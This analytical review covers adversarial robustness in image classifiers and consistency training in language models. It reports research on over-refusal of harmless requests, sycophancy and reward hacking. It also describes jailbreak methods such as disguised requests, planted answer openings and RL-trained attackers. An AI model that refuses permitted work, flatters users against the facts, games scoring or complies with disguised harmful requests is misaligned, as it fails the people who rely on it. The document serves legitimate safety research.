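The distances were also measured between existing photographs, while an attacker can create new images. Some of these no longer show their original class, which limits the robust accuracy a model can reach. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimated this limit at about 90% for CIFAR-10, well above the current 75%.

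People seem to come close to the classifier that Yang and colleagues proved exists, but Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks still place the boundaries between classes differently from people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Another 17 robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult, so the networks and people differ less often on ordinary photographs than these numbers suggest.

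### How too little data creates a cost

Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, training for robustness on limited data can make a model less accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) analysed this using linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class.

As a small example of the mechanism, suppose inputs have three features and the true value is $y = x_1 + x_2$, so the third feature is irrelevant. The only training example is $(1, 0, 0)$, with the value 1. Many weight vectors fit this example, and the usual choice is the smallest, $(1, 0, 0)$. In new data, the features vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for $x_2$ and 9 for $x_3$. The model ignores $x_2$, so its mean squared error is 1.

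We now add a perturbed copy of the training example, $(2, -1, -1)$. Its true value is still 1, so the true rule is perfectly robust to the perturbation. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$. The model now gives the same output on the clean and perturbed inputs, but partly by putting weight on the irrelevant third feature, and its error rises from 1 to 2.5.

With enough labelled examples, the model would find the true rule and lose no standard accuracy. Unlabelled examples also help, because they show that $x_3$ varies a lot. We can choose the weights that fit both examples while changing the original model's predictions on the unlabelled data the least. These weights are $(1, 0.9, 0.1)$, with an error of only 0.1, so the model is more robust and more accurate than the original. This is the linear version of robust self-training, the remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues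 propose.

Pang and colleagues blame the trade-off mainly on how researchers define robust error, but they accept that a shortage of data can also cause it. If limited data is the cause, the loss of standard accuracy should shrink as data grow, but if photographs resemble the data set of Tsipras and colleagues, the loss should persist however much data there is.

### Turning down the weight on agreement

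In TRADES, $\beta$ is the weight on agreement. Pang and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 models with different values of $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 and a million generated images, replacing the KL divergence with squared error. Wu, Song and colleagues did the same for a smaller vision transformer (ViT-B/2) with 50 million generated images.

| $\beta$ | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack | ViT-B/2, clean | ViT-B/2, AutoAttack |
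|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% | 93.07% | 70.69% |
| 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% | 93.39% | 70.98% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% | 94.07% | 71.06% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% | 95.21% | 71.22% |

Lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 2 raised the WideResNet's clean accuracy by 2.6 points and reduced its robust accuracy by 0.65 points. Both accuracies were higher at 4 than at 6. For the transformer, lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 2 reduced neither accuracy. With this much data, the common setting of 6 enforces more agreement than is needed for robustness.

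A theorem by Pang and colleagues suggests why a lower weight can be enough. If the differences between outputs are measured with a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the weight $\beta$ is at least 1, the TRADES error is at least as large as the usual robust error and at most $1 + 2\beta$ times as large. That factor is 13 when $\beta = 6$ and 5 when $\beta = 2$, so a smaller weight keeps TRADES closer to plain adversarial training. The theorem doesn't explain why the amount of data should matter. Perhaps a strong agreement penalty mainly makes up for scarce data by smoothing the model, and becomes a hindrance once there is enough data to smooth the model without it.

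Small models trained without generated data lose much more clean accuracy to the agreement penalty. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES. Lowering the penalty weight from 2.0 to 0.2 raised clean accuracy from 81.9% to 91.5%, but accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 fell from 41.5% to 3.3%. This tenfold reduction starts where the other two experiments stopped, so part of the contrast comes from the range of weights and not from the model size or the data. Somewhere below 2, the penalty becomes too weak to protect the network, and more data might not prevent that.

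The figures from these experiments are all accuracies, but they also bear on calibration. A wider gap between clean and adversarial accuracy raises the minimum combined calibration error unless mean confidence falls along with accuracy. For the WideResNet, the gap grows from 25.9 points at $\beta = 6$ to 29.2 at $\beta = 2$. A lower $\beta$ also leaves confidence freer to fall, which tends to reduce the minimum error, and without measuring ECE we can't tell which effect is larger.

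### More data, real or generated

RobustBench lists several WideResNet-70-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different sets of extra images. The generated images among these come from models trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so they require no new photographs.

| Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy lost to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% | 28.2 points |
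| 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.2% | 24.3 points |
| 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% | 22.6 points |
| 50 million from a better generator | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 points |

Clean accuracy rises by eight points from the first row to the last, and robust accuracy rises by more than thirteen. The quality of the images evidently matters too, since 50 million better images improved accuracy more than 100 million older ones. Not all of the gain is due to data, because the networks come from different papers and their training differs in other ways.

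Wu, Song and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 on different mixes of original CIFAR-10 images and generated ones, keeping everything else the same. With no generated images, the network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% generated images, it had 94.4% and 73.8%, and with only generated images, it had 94.4% and 73.6%. Transformers need a lot of data, so a WideResNet would probably gain less.

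More data also helps on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a very large transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a web-scale collection of images, beat the previous record for robust accuracy by 11.4 points.

These results support the finite-data explanation. In the data set of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that is already as robust as possible can't gain clean accuracy without losing robustness, but here both rose substantially. The results don't prove that the loss of clean accuracy will disappear. An ordinary network might also improve with 50 million generated images, so the two kinds of network should be compared using the same training data. The robust WideResNet-70-16 in the last row is about two points below the 95.3% that Bunzel uses as the ordinary baseline, but that figure comes from a smaller WideResNet trained without the generated images.

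More data should make good calibration easier, because the accuracy lost to attack shrinks. If confidence stays the same under attack, the smallest possible sum of the two calibration errors falls from 28.2 points in the first row to 22.6 in the last, and to 20.0 for the leading network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The training recipe can cancel this benefit. Bartoldson and colleagues used label smoothing of 0.1, which sets the target for the true class at 91%, while Wu, Song and colleagues used 0.4, which lowers it to 64%. If the ViT-L/2's mean confidence on clean images were close to 64%, its clean ECE would be about 32 points, since it is right 95.8% of the time. Temperature scaling could remove most of that error. RobustBench's leaderboards and VanillaBench record accuracy but not calibration, so readers can't use them to check whether these models are that underconfident.

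### Changing fewer weights

Another approach starts from an ordinary pretrained network and changes as little of it as possible. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) noticed that during adversarial training of a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total size of the gradients. They therefore use a short trial run to find the weights with the largest gradients, then train only those weights on attacked images.

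On CIFAR-10, this method was more robust than adversarial training of the whole ViT-B under all four attacks tested. It also beat LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small added matrices, by 3.0 points in clean accuracy and 2.8 points in accuracy under PGD.

Wang, Ding and Wang believe that the selected weights hold the network's robustness and that freezing the others therefore protects its clean accuracy. Their test only partly supports this. Setting the top 5% of weights to zero in a robust ViT-B cut its accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so those weights matter for recognising clean images too.

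### One network for several attack strengths

Training with a larger perturbation budget lowers standard accuracy more. Hou and Liu trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of five budgets, and then trained a single network, the threat conditional network (TCN), to cover all of them. TCN takes the expected attack strength as a second input. After each layer, it rescales and shifts the internal values by amounts that depend on that strength, which adds only 4.6% to the number of parameters. During training, the budget varies from image to image, and clean images appear more often than images perturbed at any single strength.

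| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained at 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% |
| Trained at 2/255 | 91.1% | 28.7% |
| Trained at 4/255 | 88.5% | 36.6% |
| Trained at 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| TCN, told to expect no attack | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| TCN, told to expect 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

Hou and Liu's headline result combines the best figure from each of the last two rows, 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% under attack. Getting both requires knowing whether each image has been attacked, a problem they leave to future work. Detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. If an attacker gets an image treated as clean, the network's accuracy is 11.7%.

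The last row is the fair comparison for an ordinary deployment. With the expected strength fixed at 8/255, TCN is 3.4 points more accurate on clean images and 2.1 points more accurate under attack than the network trained at that budget. The gain did not carry over to Tiny ImageNet, where a WideResNet version given the attack strength reached only 21.8% at 8/255, against 39.6% for ordinary adversarial training at that budget.

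Hou and Liu's main results are all accuracies. Their design would make calibration simpler only if the attack strength were known, because a developer could then fit a separate temperature for each strength.

### Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier

A system can also run two networks and combine their probabilities. Let $g(x)$ be the output of an accurate ordinary network and $h(x)$ that of a robust one. The simplest mixture is

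$$(1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x).$$

An attacker can make the ordinary network say anything, even give 100% to a wrong class. Suppose the robust network still gives the right class a lead of $m$ over every other class. The mixture then keeps the right answer whatever the ordinary network says, as long as

$$m > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.6$, the lead must be more than 0.67. On clean images, the ordinary network must be able to correct the robust one. If the ordinary network gives the right class a lead of 0.98 and the robust network gives a wrong class a lead of 0.2, the right class wins by $0.4 \times 0.98 - 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.27$. If the robust network gives the wrong class a lead of 0.8 instead, the mixture gets the image wrong. The method thus depends on the robust network having high confidence when it is right, even under attack, and low confidence when it is wrong.

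The audit by Grabinski and colleagues found that robust networks do tend to behave this way. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses this tendency and strengthens it by transforming the robust network's scores before mixing, with no further training. The next table compares MixedNUTS with the best single WideResNet-70-16 of standard design on each leaderboard. Both kinds of system used 50 million generated images for the robust network.

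| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single robust network | 93.3% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 69.7% | 83.1% | 41.8% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. The robust figures come from a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture, because a standard attack can easily fail against a combination of two networks. MixedNUTS also has to run a second large network, a ResNet-152, on every image.

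Mixing deliberately gives up distributional agreement. Suppose there are two classes and the robust network has weight $\alpha = 0.6$. On a clean image, the ordinary network gives the right class a probability of 99% and the robust one gives it 90%, so the mixture gives it 94%. If an attack cuts the ordinary network's probability for that class to 1% but leaves the robust network's unchanged, the mixture's falls to 54%. The predicted label stays the same, and the lower confidence is a useful warning.

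On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS loses 41.3 points of accuracy under attack, while the single network loses 32.6. For MixedNUTS to be calibrated on both clean and attacked images, its confidence would therefore have to fall more than the single network's. The leaderboard doesn't record confidence, so we can't use it to check whether this happens.

Recalibration needs more care in a mixture than in a single network, because temperature scaling only one of the two networks can change the mixture's predictions. Suppose the robust network is right about an attacked image with 75% confidence, a lead of 0.5, which is too small to outweigh the ordinary network when the attack has fooled it. A temperature of 0.5 raises the confidence to 90% and the lead to 0.8, and the mixture now gets the image right. But the same temperature raises the robust network's confidence in a wrong answer on a clean image from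 75% to 90%, and the ordinary network can no longer correct it. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities without changing any decisions has to rescale the mixture's final output.

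## Does training for agreement work in language models?

A chat model may answer a factual question correctly when asked plainly, but give a wrong answer if the user says they favour it. This tendency to go along with the user is called sycophancy. A model may also refuse a harmful request but fulfil it when it is disguised, for instance as part of a story, which is called a jailbreak. In both cases the plain request corresponds to the clean image and the added text to the perturbation, and the model should answer both versions alike. Training models to do this has made them less sycophantic and much harder to jailbreak, but some of the trained models have also lost much of their ability or begun to refuse harmless requests.

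### Where the comparison with images weakens

An attack on an image has to stay within a perturbation budget, but no norm limits what a user can add to a request, whether one word or ten pages. Researchers therefore have no fixed set of changes in which to search for the worst one, and every robustness figure refers to a particular collection of added texts or a particular attacker.

The added text can also be real information. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions suggests B. If the user was choosing only between A and B, the probability of B should rise to 73%, so the model should change its answer. For images, Pang and colleagues objected only that the ideal probabilities shift a little, not that the ideal answer changes.

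The tests described below avoid this problem because the imaginary user always suggests a wrong answer. Ignoring the user is then never a mistake, so the tests can't show whether a model has also learned to ignore users who are right.

Training for agreement preserves wrong answers as well as right ones, in language models as in image models. TRADES, the closest counterpart for images, also has a loss term for the true label, which the language-model methods here lack.

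### Using the model's own answers as targets

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways to train for agreement. The first, which James Chua and colleagues had introduced under the name bias-augmented consistency training, works on the model's output. The model answers each plain prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to produce the same answer, token by token, when it reads the altered prompt. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

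The second, activation consistency training, works on the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads the prompt. Let $h_{t,l}$ be these activations at token $t$ and layer $l$. The loss is the average over tokens and layers of

$$\big\|h_{t,l}(\text{altered prompt}) - h^{\text{start}}_{t,l}(\text{plain prompt})\big\|^2,$$

where "start" refers to a frozen copy of the model from before training. The average covers only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share, because matching more positions made training unstable. Both methods keep the plain side fixed, so training moves the altered side towards it and not the reverse.

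To test whether matching activations could work at all, Irpan and colleagues first copied them by hand from the plain prompt into the altered one. The small model Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. That is about the highest rate agreement can produce, because the model gets 39% of the plain questions wrong. If those mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time even without the suggestion.

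Training for agreement requires targets from the model itself, since training on another model's answers teaches imitation instead. Fresh targets also avoid the problems of stored answers, which may follow rules that the developer has since changed or come from a weaker model. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers by the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Answers from a model only one generation older did much less damage, so the benefit of fresh targets seems to depend on how far behind the other model is.

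### Results for sycophancy and harmful requests

The sycophancy training questions came from three public collections, and the test questions came from MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that the user had suggested. Preference training, one of the baselines, rewards the model's answer to the plain prompt over its answer to the altered one.

| Model | Untrained | Output training | Activation training | Preference training | GPT-3.5's answers |
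|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

The two agreement methods did about equally well on the Gemma models, with gains of roughly 10 to 15 points, and changed accuracy on the plain questions by less than three points. The gains on Gemini were small. By the same reasoning as before, perfect agreement would have brought Gemini to about 97%, so output training closed less than a third of the gap.

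For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only the training pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then tested the models on two sets of disguised harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | ClearHarm, harmful requests answered | WildguardTest, harmful requests answered | XSTest, harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered |
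|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Output training almost stopped the attacks on ClearHarm, but wrongful refusals on WildJailbreak rose from about 2% to 27%. That rise is too large to be chance, even with only 105 prompts, though the smaller change on XSTest, with 86 prompts, could be due to chance. With activation training, the model refused fewer harmless requests but still answered half of the disguised harmful requests on ClearHarm.

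Wrongful refusals are unsurprising here because every target in the training set is a refusal. A model that refuses everything fits the data perfectly, much as a constant output satisfies an agreement penalty. Developers normally mix in harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers, but Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation. They expect such a mixture to fix the problem, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Wrongful refusals also varied by model. In Gemma 3 27B, output training cut the share of ClearHarm requests answered from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share for XSTest stayed at 93.0%.

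### Correcting the model's answers as it writes them

Output training uses fixed texts that the model wrote before training began. In use, a model continues its own text, and if it starts to go along with the user, it is in a situation that those texts never covered. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore have the model answer the altered prompt afresh at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain prompt and scores each token $y_t$ of that answer:

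$$\log p_{\text{model}}(y_t \mid \text{altered prompt}) - \log p_{\text{frozen}}(y_t \mid \text{plain prompt}).$$

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the answer already written. Suppose the next token is the answer letter, and the user has suggested C. The model gives C 60% and D 30%, while the frozen copy gives C 5% and D 90%. If the model writes C, the difference is 2.5, and training makes C less likely. If it writes D, the difference is −1.1, and training makes D more likely. The average difference over the model's choices is the KL divergence from the altered output to the plain one. TRADES uses the same divergence with the two outputs swapped.

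Han and colleagues tested three models on 6,000 pairs of plain and altered exam questions. The third column below is the difference between two of their measures and shows how often the model chose the same wrong option when nobody had suggested it.

| Model and training | Wrong option chosen when suggested | Wrong option chosen when not suggested | Same answer to both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
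| Qwen3-8B, none | 16.5% | 6.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, output | 12.9% | 6.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 8.6% | 6.1% | 89.5% |
| Nemotron-30B, none | 18.8% | 5.5% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-30B, output | 12.0% | 5.4% | 86.0% |
| Nemotron-30B, on-policy | 8.9% | 5.4% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 10.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, output | 8.7% | 5.4% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 6.7% | 5.5% | 90.3% |

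On-policy training removed most of the user's influence in all three models. The third column hardly changes, so the models kept making their own mistakes at about the same rate, as expected from training that only targets agreement. One measure isn't enough to judge the training, because output training made Qwen3-8B follow the user less often but hardly improved its label agreement.

In a third task, Han and colleagues reversed the pair, so that the model learned to imitate responses to the longer prompt. The frozen copy's prompt included a relevant safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for small children, and the model had to answer as if its own prompt included the fact too. On-policy training did better than output training in two of three models and equally well in the third.

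### A stronger attack, and the ability lost

The two methods performed almost equally well on a fixed set of disguised harmful requests. The untrained models answered 32% to 38% of these requests, while the trained models answered at most about 4%. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. Each attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests that it hadn't trained on. The table gives the attackers' success rates, along with scores on three tests of ability: graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

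| Model and training | Attack success | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, output | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, output | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
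| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, output | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

(The paper's abstract puts the average success of output training's defence at 87%, but these detailed results imply about 90%.)

The untrained models look moderately safe against the fixed requests but have almost no defence against the trained attacker, so testing with a weak attack is as misleading here as it is for images. The perfect defence of gpt-oss-20b after output training is worth little, because the model could no longer do much else. It scored 3.5% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, which suggests that it mostly failed to give a usable answer.

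On-policy training did less damage, but Qwen3-8B still lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, which is more than the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title. The losses were smaller in the sycophancy experiments, where output training lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about seven points of the original.

Some of the contrast may come from the training settings. For harmful requests, output training used a learning rate ten times that of on-policy training and only one target answer per request, while on-policy training sampled three to eight new answers at each step. A comparison at equal learning rates would show how much of the damage is due to fixed targets. On-policy training was also slower, taking about 16 hours per sycophancy run, compared with less than half an hour for output training.

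The attacker started from examples of the same general kind of disguise that the defence had trained on, so its failure is little evidence that the defence would work against very different kinds. On-policy training generates new answers at every step but keeps the altered prompts fixed, whereas adversarial training for images would search for new altered inputs as the model changes.

### Matching different parts of the network

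*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared four places to enforce agreement: the output, the activations passed between layers, the intermediate values inside each layer's feed-forward block, and the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The three internal methods worked best against sycophancy and disguised requests. On one test, matching attention weights reduced the effect of the user's suggestion to 2% of its original size.

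Output training worked better than internal matching where the problem develops during an answer or a conversation. It eliminated the extra compliance that an attacker gains by planting the opening words of the model's answer. Internal matching can't help much in that case because a language model processes text from left to right. Words planted after the request don't change the activations on the request, so those activations already match.

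Output training also reduced the distressed-sounding replies that Gemma models produce when a user keeps rejecting their answers, while all three internal methods made them more common. In another test, facts about a harmful historical figure led a model to answer as that person. Output training with facts about one such figure stopped the model from adopting any of 44 personas, including 43 it had not been trained on.

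Gautam and colleagues then checked whether training against one problem helped with others, using Gemma 3 27B. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Training | Sycophancy, relative to untrained | Harmful requests answered | Distress score (0 to 10) | Extra compliance after a planted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy, feed-forward values | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
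| Disguised requests, output | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Distress, output | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Output training on disguised requests more than halved sycophancy, although the training data contained none. It was meant to reduce the share of harmful requests the model answered, but that share was 49% before training and 51% after. For a model of the same name and size, Irpan and colleagues had reported a fall from 76.4% to 11.0% on ClearHarm. The two teams used different training data, and their tests probably differed too, since the rates before training were so far apart. It is unclear what explains the conflict. The transfer from sycophancy to harmful requests, which the paper's summary lists as a success, is two percentage points in this table.

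The most worrying result is in the last row, where training the model to respond calmly to repeated rejection raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is appropriate for a frustrating puzzle but not for a dangerous request. Whether agreement carries over seems to depend on whether the two situations call for the same response.

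The three internal methods also shift the activations in similar directions, while output training shifts them in a different one. Irpan and colleagues likewise found that output training increased the distance between the activations on the plain and altered prompts, even as it made the answers agree. So in these models, stable answers don't require stable internal representations, as Wang, Ye and colleagues argued for image classifiers.

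### When the plain answer is already bad

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained open models to misbehave in four ways and then applied consistency training. Output training reduced the rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, by 48.5 percentage points, and activation training reduced it by 55.2. But sycophancy increased by 10.0 points with output training and 18.8 with activation training. The increase with activation training appeared in 18 of 20 runs, while the increase with output training appeared in only 13 and could be chance.

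Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with earlier results to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues began with models whose plain answers were mostly good, while Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, and their plain answers often showed it. This explanation fits the general argument, but it is harder to apply to their arithmetic example, where the plain prompt contains no claim for the model to agree with. Africa and Mani also propose that training for agreement suppresses erratic behaviour, such as reward hacking, and strengthens behaviour that varies little, such as praising the user.

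Ordinary chat training largely protected against increased sycophancy. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in a Llama model without chat training but barely changed it in the chat version. The danger is greatest for developers who apply consistency training before chat training, or who don't check the plain answers first.

### Confidence stated in words

Many chat models don't reveal their probabilities, so users ask them to state their confidence, as in "B, 80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can lower these figures. Their attacks replace, swap or remove words, or add typing errors, and keep the changes that lower the stated confidence. The attacks use a similarity score, instead of a norm, to try to preserve the question's meaning.

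The word changes lowered confidence on 42.5% of the questions put to Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. The average drop was 17.6 points on those questions and 7.6 points over all questions. Answers were less stable than confidence, and the attack changed 42% of the right ones and 74% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o was more resistant, but the same attack still lowered its confidence by 4.8 points on average and changed 13% of its right answers.

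A string of words added to the system prompt, the instructions a chat model receives before the user's question, can affect the model's response to every later question. The most effective string lowered average confidence by 29.5 points in one setting, but the average drop was 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. Common defences, such as rewording the prompt before the model reads it, often changed the stated confidence even without an attack.

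A model's stated confidence, and how much an attack lowers it, also depend on how the user asks for it. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, a synonym attack lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence from 69.5% to 62.4% when the model rated each step of its reasoning. When it gave only an answer and a confidence score, the attack lowered its average confidence from 94.7% to 94.4%.

Steadier confidence isn't necessarily better. Obadinma and Zhu removed words from questions, most important first, and found that average confidence changed by less than 15 points even when most of the question was gone. Existing attacks designed to cause mistakes also reduced accuracy while lowering confidence by at most five points. If accuracy falls by 20 points and confidence by 5, the calibration errors on the clean and attacked questions must add up to at least 15 points, by the same inequality as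 for images. Attacks aimed at confidence instead leave the models noticeably underconfident.

### Does consistency training improve calibration?

None of the four papers on consistency training reports calibration error in its main results, either before or after training. The closest evidence is from Pinneri and Louizos, who lowered ECE by training guard models on reworded answers, but guard models only classify text.

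The two main forms, output training and on-policy training, may affect calibration differently. Suppose a model gives D a probability of 60% on the plain question. If the training target is the model's most likely answer, as in the sycophancy experiments of Han and colleagues, output training pushes the probability of D on the altered question towards 100%, so it may teach overconfidence, as a one-hot label does. On-policy training compares probabilities, and its loss is lowest when D also gets 60% on the altered question. If the model was calibrated on the plain questions and the user's remark carries no information, it would then be calibrated on the altered ones too.

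Testing this prediction should take little work. For two of their three models, Han and colleagues already read off the probability of each answer letter on both versions of every question, and calculating ECE requires only those probabilities and the correct answers.
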